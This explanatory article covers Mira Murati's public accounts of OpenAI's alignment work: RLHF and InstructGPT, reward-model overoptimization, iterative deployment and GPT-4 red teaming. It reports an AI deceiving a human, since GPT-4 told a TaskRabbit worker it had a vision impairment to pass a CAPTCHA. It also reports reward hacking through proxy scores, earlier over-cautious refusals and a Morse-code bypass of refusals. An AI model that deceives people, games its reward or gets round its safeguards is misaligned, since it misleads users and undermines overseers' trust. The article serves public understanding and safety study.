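# How Mira Murati explained OpenAI's alignment methods, 2022–2024

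## Murati's role and the training method she was describing

Mira Murati, an engineer, was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from May 2022 to September 2024. She joined OpenAI in 2018 after working on the Model X at Tesla and then at Leap Motion, which developed hand-gesture controls for computers. Fast Company Middle East's *How OpenAI CTO Mira Murati became one of tech's most influential innovators* lists vice president of applied AI and partnerships among her early posts at OpenAI. MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Mira Murati*, lists manager of the reinforcement learning and safety research teams. When she became chief technology officer, Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, credited her with having led research, product and partnerships for the previous 18 months.

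In November 2023 OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive and put Murati in his place. In its announcement, OpenAI described her as already leading the company's research, product and safety functions. She left in September 2024, on the same day as the chief research officer and a vice president of research (Axios, *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*, 2024). She now heads the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab. In June 2026 she previewed its work in her first appearance in 18 months (Dina, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, 2026).

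Murati explained OpenAI's methods to the public mostly in interviews. The investor Reid Hoffman interviewed her and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for Greylock's podcast *AI's Human Factor* (2022), released on 27 September 2022. Fast Company Middle East quoted her in a profile that opens in late January 2023, and Fortune published a long question-and-answer interview, *Who is Mira Murati?* (Robison and Lev-Ram, 2023), on 5 October 2023. She also spoke to TIME, the Associated Press and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2023, and gave more interviews in 2024. Editors trimmed most of the printed interviews. Robison and Lev-Ram say they edited theirs for brevity and clarity, and profile writers choose which of her sentences to quote, so Murati may have made qualifications that were not printed.

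Murati managed this research. The central paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), introduced InstructGPT, a set of versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Murati is not among the paper's 20 authors or the dozens of colleagues thanked in its acknowledgements. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the team. Going by Altman's figure of 18 months, Murati took charge of research around November 2020, and OpenAI first deployed an early InstructGPT in January 2021, so she was responsible for the work for most of its duration.

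### Why a base model does not reliably follow instructions

GPT-3 is a base model, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of internet text. When someone types an instruction, a base model continues the text in a plausible way. The continuation is often not an answer, because instructions on web pages are often followed by something else.

The longer version of the paper gives two examples. The researchers asked the largest GPT-3 model, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more writing assignments, as if the request were the first item on a worksheet. They also asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, and it replied with four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT wrote the frog story and explained the code, though not quite correctly. The researchers chose these prompts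 to illustrate the difference between the models, but they did not select among the outputs. Leike described the same behavior to Axios, saying GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage" (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

GPT-3 often had the ability to answer even when it failed to. On repeated tries it answered the code question about half the time, and users could get better behavior from it by putting a few worked examples before their request. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), therefore described the new training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and said that the procedure could teach the model little that was new. A larger base model does not solve the problem by itself, because it is also trained to predict the next word.

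### From video clips to written answers

The remedy came from research on game-playing programs and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This works well when a programmer can write down what deserves reward, but often nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A simple formula for success would probably lead to behavior that satisfies the formula but isn't what the cook wanted.

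Their alternative was to have people compare. A person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns to assign rewards so that the clips people chose come out ahead. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

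Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Meanwhile, the system trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted reward, and people next judge clips of its latest behavior.

This took little human time. Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison, and between half an hour and five hours of their time was enough for the system to learn most of the Atari games and robot tasks without access to the real score. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring formula. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training, because otherwise the system could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward, a problem that also occurs with language models.

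John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder and InstructGPT coauthor, told Manke in an interview for UC Berkeley that this was the first paper to look like what OpenAI later did with ChatGPT. The company's safety team then applied the method to language models that summarize text, and Schulman joined that work around the time GPT-3 finished training. By then the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

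### InstructGPT's three steps

Through the contracting firms Upwork and Scale AI, OpenAI hired about 40 labelers to write and rank answers. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content. The next section discusses whether 40 contractors can represent everyone else. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an early InstructGPT on OpenAI's test page, where a notice told them that the company might train on what they typed. The longer version of the paper lists the training data for the three steps as follows:

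| Step | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Example answers | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| 2. Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote example answers of the kind they thought a good model would give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labelers also had to write most of the prompts for this step, since customers seldom sent plain instructions to a model that could not follow them. The resulting model already behaved roughly like an assistant, and the later steps started from it.

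**A reward model trained on rankings.** For each prompt, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting yields many comparisons. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less-liked answer $y_l$, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

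$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's number. This is the 2017 formula in another form, with written answers in place of clips.

If the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.0, the difference is 1.0. Since $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first answer. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeler prefers the second, the difference is −1.0 and the loss is 1.31. The correction to the model is also nearly three times as large in the second case, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome (0.73 against 0.27). Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same results. This is why OpenAI afterwards shifted the whole scale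 so that the labelers' own answers averaged zero.

The reward models predicted labelers' choices nearly as often as the labelers agreed with each other, which was about 73% of the time. In a test that divided the labelers into five groups, reward models trained on four of the groups predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining group's 69.6% of the time.

**Reinforcement learning against the reward model.** In the last step nobody ranks anything. The model from step one receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would go wrong in the way Christiano and colleagues had seen. The reward model is only an estimate of what labelers like, and enough optimization will find answers that score well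 without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi^{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the step-one model gave it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. If an answer with a reward of 2.0 has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1 (a value chosen only for illustration), the penalty is 0.23, which reduces the reward to 1.77.

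As a side effect, the procedure made models worse at some standard academic tests, such as reading comprehension, a loss the researchers call an "alignment tax." They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original next-word training into the third step. This worked better than increasing the drift penalty, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. The paper's main results are for the version of InstructGPT trained with this mixture.

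### What the training changed

In the result that drew the most attention, labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also report that labelers chose a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

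The researchers checked two ways the comparison could have been unfair. Many of the test prompts were intended for an instruction-following model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. The results barely changed. The judges might also have favored InstructGPT because their own rankings had helped train it, but a second group of labelers who had produced no training data preferred it at about the same rate. The results measure which answers contractors preferred on the kinds of tasks OpenAI's customers had in 2022, not whether the small model knew more than the large one.

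InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These rates cover only tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, so they don't measure how often the model makes things up when it answers from memory. TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, comes closer to measuring this. The gains there were small, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. An automatic scoring method initially made the gains look bigger, until two outside researchers pointed out the error.

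InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This fits how OpenAI trained the model. Labelers were told during training to put helpfulness to the user first, and a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following bad ones. The researchers also tested for bias, using pairs of sentences that differ in, say, a person's gender and checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to one than the other. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on these tests, and it scored worse when instructed to be respectful.

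Some of InstructGPT's remaining faults show how the reward model can pass on the labelers' habits. InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect this happened because they had instructed labelers to reward modesty about what one knows.

### Cost, and the models customers actually used

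This training took far less computing than building GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports 60 petaflop/s-days for the final 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT and 4.9 for the step-one model, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second.) Together, the two models took about 1.8% of GPT-3's computing, which is consistent with the figure of under 2% in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). That post also reports about 20,000 hours of human feedback. This was a strong argument for a company with customers, because at the time money spent on feedback improved the product more than money spent on size.

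However, OpenAI did not always train its deployed models with the paper's method. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, the company wrote that the deployed models used a "slightly different" training method. A LessWrong discussion, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, gives the details that OpenAI later released. The company trained text-davinci-002, one of the models it sold, only to imitate labelers' answers and model outputs that labelers had rated seven out of seven. Human judgments still shaped that model through the choice of examples, but its training left out the third step, reinforcement learning. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning. In August 2022 OpenAI called RLHF its main technique for aligning deployed models, which is true of text-davinci-002 only if the term covers any training on human ratings.

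RLHF has since become one of several training stages. Developers now combine it with reinforcement learning on problems a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, and they often use AI models for some of the judging that labelers once did.

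## What she meant by alignment and how she explained human feedback

Murati gave her clearest definition of alignment in a 2023 conversation with the investor Martin Casado, published by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Casado asked whether "alignment and safety" meant that a model is correct and does what people want, or that it protects them from harm. Murati said she generally uses alignment to mean that a model follows its user's intentions and does "exactly the thing that you want." She said safety also includes other things, such as misuse, where a user deliberately tries to get harmful output.

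Under this definition, a model can be both aligned and dangerous. If a fraudster asks for a convincing phishing email and gets one, the model has done what its user intended. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers also wanted InstructGPT to act on users' intentions, but they counted staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or harmful output among a user's "implicit" intentions. That is reasonable for most users, who don't want a model to lie to them or insult them. But it doesn't work for the fraudster, and Murati's distinction is clearer in that case.

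Murati described the target of alignment differently in her 2022 talk for Greylock, her essay of the same year, *Language & Coding Creativity*, and an April 2023 Associated Press interview, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*.

| Where | What the system should match | What she was describing |
|---|---|---|
| Greylock, 2022 | What "the operator actually wants" | InstructGPT |
| *Language & Coding Creativity*, 2022 | "Human values," meaning more truthful and harmless | More capable future models |
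| SecurityWeek, 2023 | "Human intentions" | Future AI with human-level ability |
| SecurityWeek, 2023 | "Human preferences" | ChatGPT's training |
| a16z, 2023 | "Human values" | The original purpose of RLHF |
| a16z, 2023 | "The user's intent" | Alignment in general |

People speak loosely in interviews, and some of these phrases overlap, but they can call for different behavior. An operator, if that means the business that builds a product on the model, may want something its users don't. The InstructGPT researchers give the example of a customer that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. Labelers' preferences can also differ from a user's intentions, because the labelers who ranked answers had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the writer wanted. The researchers cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes instructions, intentions,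 preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. They say they chose inferred user intention for simplicity.

### The shoplifting example

In a June interview, On with Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024), Murati explained the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. She gave an example that can be used to test these differences. If a model is instructed to be very helpful and also not to break the law, the two instructions conflict when someone asks it for shoplifting tips.

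If alignment means following the user's intent, the model should supply the tips. If it means doing what the operator wants, the answer depends on the business, since a company that trains store detectives might want the model to supply them and the maker of a homework app would not. If it means matching human preferences, the answer depends on what the people ranking the responses favor, and OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first during training. Of her phrases, only "human values," by which she meant being truthful and harmless, clearly implies that the model should decline.

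Murati then made the case harder by supposing that the model might give advice on avoiding shoplifting and accidentally include methods a thief could use. She said this was less a matter of model behavior and "more on the person," and called it misuse. This is consistent with her 2023 definition, which puts misuse outside alignment but treats it as a safety problem. OpenAI therefore still has to decide how much detail the model should give to someone whose purpose it can't check. She told Swisher that the document reflects decisions OpenAI makes internally and with the people it pays to label data. In practice, then, the models were also supposed to follow the company's own rules, though she didn't mention those rules when she described what models should be aligned with.

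### Why people should not write the goal by hand

Murati told a16z that ChatGPT grew out of OpenAI's thinking, more than five years earlier, about how to make an AI system safe. She said people should not necessarily write the system's goal themselves, because they would have to use a proxy (a simpler stand-in) for a complex goal, and getting it wrong "could be very dangerous." The alternative was to let the system learn from human feedback. Her account fairly summarizes the argument in the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which gives the example of a robot that cannot learn to scramble an egg from a simple formula.

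She described the training to the Associated Press as an attempt to "amplify what's considered good behavior and then de-amplify what's considered bad behavior." *Language & Coding Creativity* uses nearly the same wording, with "inhibiting" in place of "de-amplify." Both phrasings fit InstructGPT's third step, and they correctly suggest that the training mostly changes how often a model does things it can already do.

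Her description leaves out the reward model, which gives the scores. Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, called it "the really critical piece of our method" when Arize interviewed him and his colleague Ryan Lowe for *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*. Ouyang compared the reward model to the score in a video game, or to a teacher.

The omission matters because the reward model is a proxy too. RLHF replaces a proxy that people wrote with one that a network learned from examples. That is usually an improvement. Even *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a critical survey of the method, credits RLHF with reducing the problem compared with hand-written goals. But the danger Murati described remains. A model can learn to score well without doing what people want,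 either because the reward model misjudges what labelers would like or because labelers like something that isn't good. Lowe told Arize that the training optimizes for outputs that "sound good to humans," and that more powerful models might find tricky ways to get high scores.

### What happens when a model is optimized too hard

OpenAI had already measured the first kind of failure when Murati gave her 2023 interviews. Researchers need a huge number of human judgments to find out when a reward model starts to disagree with people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the "gold" model. They used it to judge pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3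 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those judgments. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimized either by reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT, or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which has the language model write $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score, which was the standard that counted, rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Anyone watching only the proxy score would have thought the model was still improving.

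Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point (it is the average of the logarithm in InstructGPT's drift penalty). Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast optimization helps at the start, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain later. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For illustration, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$ and falls to zero at $d = 4$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

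One likely cause is that the proxy learns a rule that holds only within its training data. If longer answers are usually better there, the proxy may always score longer answers higher, and the language model will then write longer and longer answers. The researchers report seeing this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimized models gave very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

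Larger proxies and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. In these experiments, the drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not produce a better gold score for a given amount of drift, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Because the gold model is not a person, the experiment does not test the second kind of failure, where labelers themselves prefer an answer that only looks right. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they advised caution in applying the formulas to stronger systems.

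Researchers are still working out how much optimization a reward model can take. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, to find out how the safe amount depends on the quantity of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

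$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

So once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no real improvement and may do harm. More data raises the achievable gain, but very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

InstructGPT was Murati's main example of alignment research put to use. She told a16z that OpenAI took prompts from customers, had contractors generate feedback, and trained models that were much more likely to follow the user's intent. With this work, she said, safety stopped being something that "you sit around and you talk about." The year before, she had told Greylock that InstructGPT was the first time safety had moved from theory into practice, where it "merges with capabilities." She argued that the safer model would force a standard on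 the rest of the industry because it was also more useful.

The InstructGPT researchers made much the same argument. They wrote that alignment research had been fairly abstract and that they had now tested it on a product with real customers. They also worried that developers might not adopt a safety method that made models worse, so they were encouraged that the loss of performance was small. Ouyang told Arize that the alignment team was not necessarily trying to make models better, though this sometimes happened as a side effect.

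At Greylock, Murati said OpenAI had used feedback from its users. Her a16z version is closer to the paper, in which customers supplied most of the prompts but the contractors judged the outputs. This difference affects whose wishes the model learned, and Ouyang and colleagues are much more careful on that question than Murati was. They write that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'." Murati told a16z that OpenAI was trying to align its systems to human values. That may have been the long-term aim, but Ouyang and colleagues do not claim to have achieved it.

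The researchers describe several groups who influenced the result. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's own researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and used a shared chat room to answer their questions about difficult cases. Customers decided what the prompts were about. For most of the project, these customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the company's own networks. People who never used the product but might be affected by it had no part in the process.

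Averaging labelers' preferences adds another problem. Because of cost, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most of the comparisons, so it usually could not tell where a second labeler would have disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group. Casper and colleagues go further and call it a fundamental error to fit one reward model to people who want different things. The usual methods treat disagreement as random noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

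Comparisons also record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, A and B. An evaluator always values A at 1. The evaluator values B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they recognize its value, and at 0 in the rest. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the system learns to prefer A.

The best evidence that 40 contractors could stand in for everyone else is that the second group of labelers liked InstructGPT about as much. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely picked up the quirks of its own labelers. But OpenAI hired both groups through the same two firms, and the result doesn't show whether people in other countries, or people who don't speak English, would agree with the labelers. Lowe told Arize that he wanted to move beyond aligning models to "the average labeler," and that OpenAI did not want to be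 a "moral dictator." The paper suggests models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but concedes that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

### Was the more useful model also safer?

Murati told Greylock that the InstructGPT models were "more helpful and safe." Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, was more guarded when OpenAI announced them. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune article, reports Leike's warning that InstructGPT would still sometimes ignore an instruction or say something toxic, and that it could produce violent prose and false information. Leike also said it followed instructions so well that someone could easily make it more racist or sexist.

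The researchers call this obedience perhaps their models' greatest limitation. It also illustrates the difference between alignment and safety that Murati described to a16z a year after the Greylock talk. By her 2023 definition, InstructGPT clearly improved alignment but had mixed results for safety. Her claim that safety merged with capabilities holds for ordinary users, who want accurate and inoffensive answers, but not for misuse, because a more capable assistant is also more useful to people who want to cause harm.

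Murati meant the merger as praise, but some people concerned about AI risk saw it as RLHF's main flaw. They argued that if the method chiefly makes models more useful, then safety researchers had helped make them more profitable and bring dangerous systems closer. Casper and colleagues make a different main criticism. They call RLHF useful but insufficient, and want developers to combine it with other safeguards whose weaknesses don't overlap.

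Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work and wrote the original proposal for InstructGPT, defended the research in 2023. He argued that researchers can't make progress on harder alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems, build on the same techniques. He thought RLHF had added little to the industry's profits so far, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought somebody would have developed it anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He also warned against assuming that every advance in RLHF is an advance in alignment.

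One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

Murati's account partly supports him. She told a16z that ChatGPT and the models OpenAI already sold to developers were "fundamentally the same technology," with RLHF as perhaps a small difference, and that the public reacted to them in totally different ways. But labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model trained only on example answers, which counts against the idea that imitation was nearly as good. RLHF clearly made the product better, but both sides were guessing about how much sooner dangerous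 systems will arrive because of it.

### The Kenyan contractors

Casper and colleagues also raise the treatment of the workers, citing press reports that OpenAI had paid people in Kenya less than $2 an hour for mentally and emotionally demanding work. An interviewer asked Murati about this in GoTranscript's *Inside OpenAI*. She replied that OpenAI sometimes needs contractors to work at scale, that it had chosen this contractor for its "known safety standards," and that it had since stopped working with it. She agreed that the work was difficult and said that OpenAI shares mental health and wellness standards with its contractors. She did not address the pay, at least in the transcript.

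The interviewer described the Kenyan workers' job as making answers less toxic, which makes it easy to confuse with RLHF. The workers read disturbing passages and labeled what was in them so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognize such text. InstructGPT's labelers were a different group who wrote and ranked answers, though they also had to flag sexual and violent content in the answers they judged.

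## Red teaming and learning from real-world use

Training on human feedback can correct only the faults that somebody has noticed. Murati argued that OpenAI would miss important faults if it kept its models in the laboratory, so it should let people use them early, in small numbers at first. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It releases a model to growing groups of users and uses what it learns to change the model and its safeguards. It also relies on red teaming, in which people look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm.

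Murati argued most fully for learning from real-world use in her 2022 talk for Greylock. She said researchers predict which risk will matter most from what they see in the lab, but OpenAI had several times found after a release that its prediction was wrong. Once it knew how people used a model, it could build safeguards against the risks it saw and open access further. She thought these safeguards were "probably not future-proof," but they were a starting point. A year later she told a16z that OpenAI had decided to make products because it believed it could not develop AI well without feedback from real users. She called this belief a hypothesis.

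The plan depends on being able to reverse a release. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to a model running on OpenAI's computers. The company could watch how people used the model and limit or cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had downloaded it.

Learning from real-world use also depends on AI improving gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states this assumption. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system." If a new model could suddenly do something far more dangerous than the last one, experience with the last one would be a poor guide. In the same document, OpenAI contrasted this approach with its caution over GPT-2, which it at first declined to release. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused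 the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had in fact released GPT-2 in part and then in full some months later, which looks a lot like iterative deployment.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3 and DALL-E

OpenAI first allowed customers to use GPT-3 for search and for classification, where the model sorts text into categories. Murati told Greylock that the company was not yet comfortable with open-ended writing. It asked outside experts to red-team the model, had trusted users look for ways it might fail, and then added safeguards. OpenAI had been convinced that misinformation would be the most important risk, but Murati said spam turned out to be a much bigger one.

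OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Brundage and seven colleagues wrote six months before her talk, broadly supports this. OpenAI had designed its early rules and monitoring around misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software. It then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. But the post gives no breakdown of the cases and, unlike Murati, does not rank spam above misinformation. She was also thanked for comments on it, so the two accounts are not independent.

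Even a full count would have been hard to interpret, because it would include only the misuse OpenAI detected. Spammers send large amounts of similar text, while people running a propaganda campaign have good reason to hide what they are doing. Brundage and his colleagues asked what kinds of incidents OpenAI might still be missing. OpenAI caught GPT-3 customers sending spam, which is good evidence that it had overlooked a problem but weak evidence that misinformation was a smaller one.

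The post has a better example of a safeguard that changed after release. OpenAI expected propagandists to use GPT-3 for long misleading articles, so it limited the length of the model's output. When it tested longer outputs with a few customers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater danger. OpenAI also used what it learned to build classifiers (programs that recognize particular kinds of content) and filter the training data for later models with them.

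OpenAI admitted to some mistakes. It had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it had not filtered toxic text out of the training data as heavily as it might have. It had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on such cases. Its internal studies of the models' effects on society had often "raised more questions than answers."

Murati described a different problem, with DALL-E, in an Associated Press interview carried by SecurityWeek. She said OpenAI had changed the ratio of female to male images in the training data to reduce harmful bias in the image generator. Many of the images were sexual, so the change produced a new bias and OpenAI had to adjust the data again. She advised checking what else each correction disrupts. She did not say whether OpenAI found the second bias before or after releasing the model, so the story supports repeated testing,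 which a lab can do privately, more than it supports public release.

### ChatGPT and the six months before GPT-4

According to Murati, ChatGPT began partly as safety work for GPT-4. She told a16z that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it decided to spend six months on the model's alignment and safety. One of its main options was to give researchers ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, and use their feedback to make GPT-4 more reliable. Conversation suits this purpose because a user can correct the model and ask it to try again.

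The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, supports her account. It says that GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. To reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact), OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them to help train GPT-4's reward models. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 then scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding hallucinations when answering without a source text.

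But the release was not as limited as her argument requires. She told the Associated Press that OpenAI had tried the system with a small trusted group, found that it needed more data from more people, and released ChatGPT as a "research preview, not a product." OpenAI did not foresee how many people would use it and, despite calling it a preview, had little control over how many people it was experimenting on once anyone could sign up.

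Murati also cited the six months as proof that OpenAI had not rushed GPT-4. OpenAI reports in the system card that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes to the model. It had also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up a race between developers and lower their safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce that risk, but OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

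### What the GPT-4 red team found

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions of GPT-4 and versions with some of the planned safeguards. The testing went in rounds. OpenAI first guessed where the risks were highest, then had the experts probe those areas, changed the model and tested again.

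| Area | What testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines | GPT-4 sometimes saved hours, but often gave vague or wrong answers, and it did not design new biochemical substances |
| Cybersecurity | Asked it to find and exploit software flaws and to write phishing emails | It explained some flaws and wrote realistic emails, but was poor at building attacks |
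| Chemistry | Connected it to tools for searching, planning and buying | It found purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug, and the same method might work for dangerous compounds |
| Acting alone | Tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources | It could not do so effectively |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran the last of these tests. In one task GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. It messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal what it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

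Red teaming by experts brings in knowledge that ordinary labelers lack. A labeler can see that a request for a poison is suspicious, but it takes a chemist to tell whether the recipe would work. The experts' prompts were also used in training, along with prompts from users who had agreed to it. For some of these prompts, OpenAI had a GPT-4 classifier check the model's answer against written rules and added the result to the reward. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and also for not refusing safe ones, since earlier versions had become too cautious. GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

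A red team can show that a failure is possible, but it can't rule out other failures, and it gives little idea of how often one will occur once millions of people are using the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise was not comprehensive. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how they probed the model's politics and values. ARC could not train the model further for the task, and it never tested the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI concluded that ARC would have to test that version and train it further for the task before anyone could judge it reliably.

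Users kept finding weaknesses after the launch. Shane Jones, a software engineer, was the first to report publicly that GPT-4 would sometimes pass along an image request written in Morse code that it refused in plain English. Murati had this kind of discovery in mind, because nobody can predict everything people will try.

### The public as test subject

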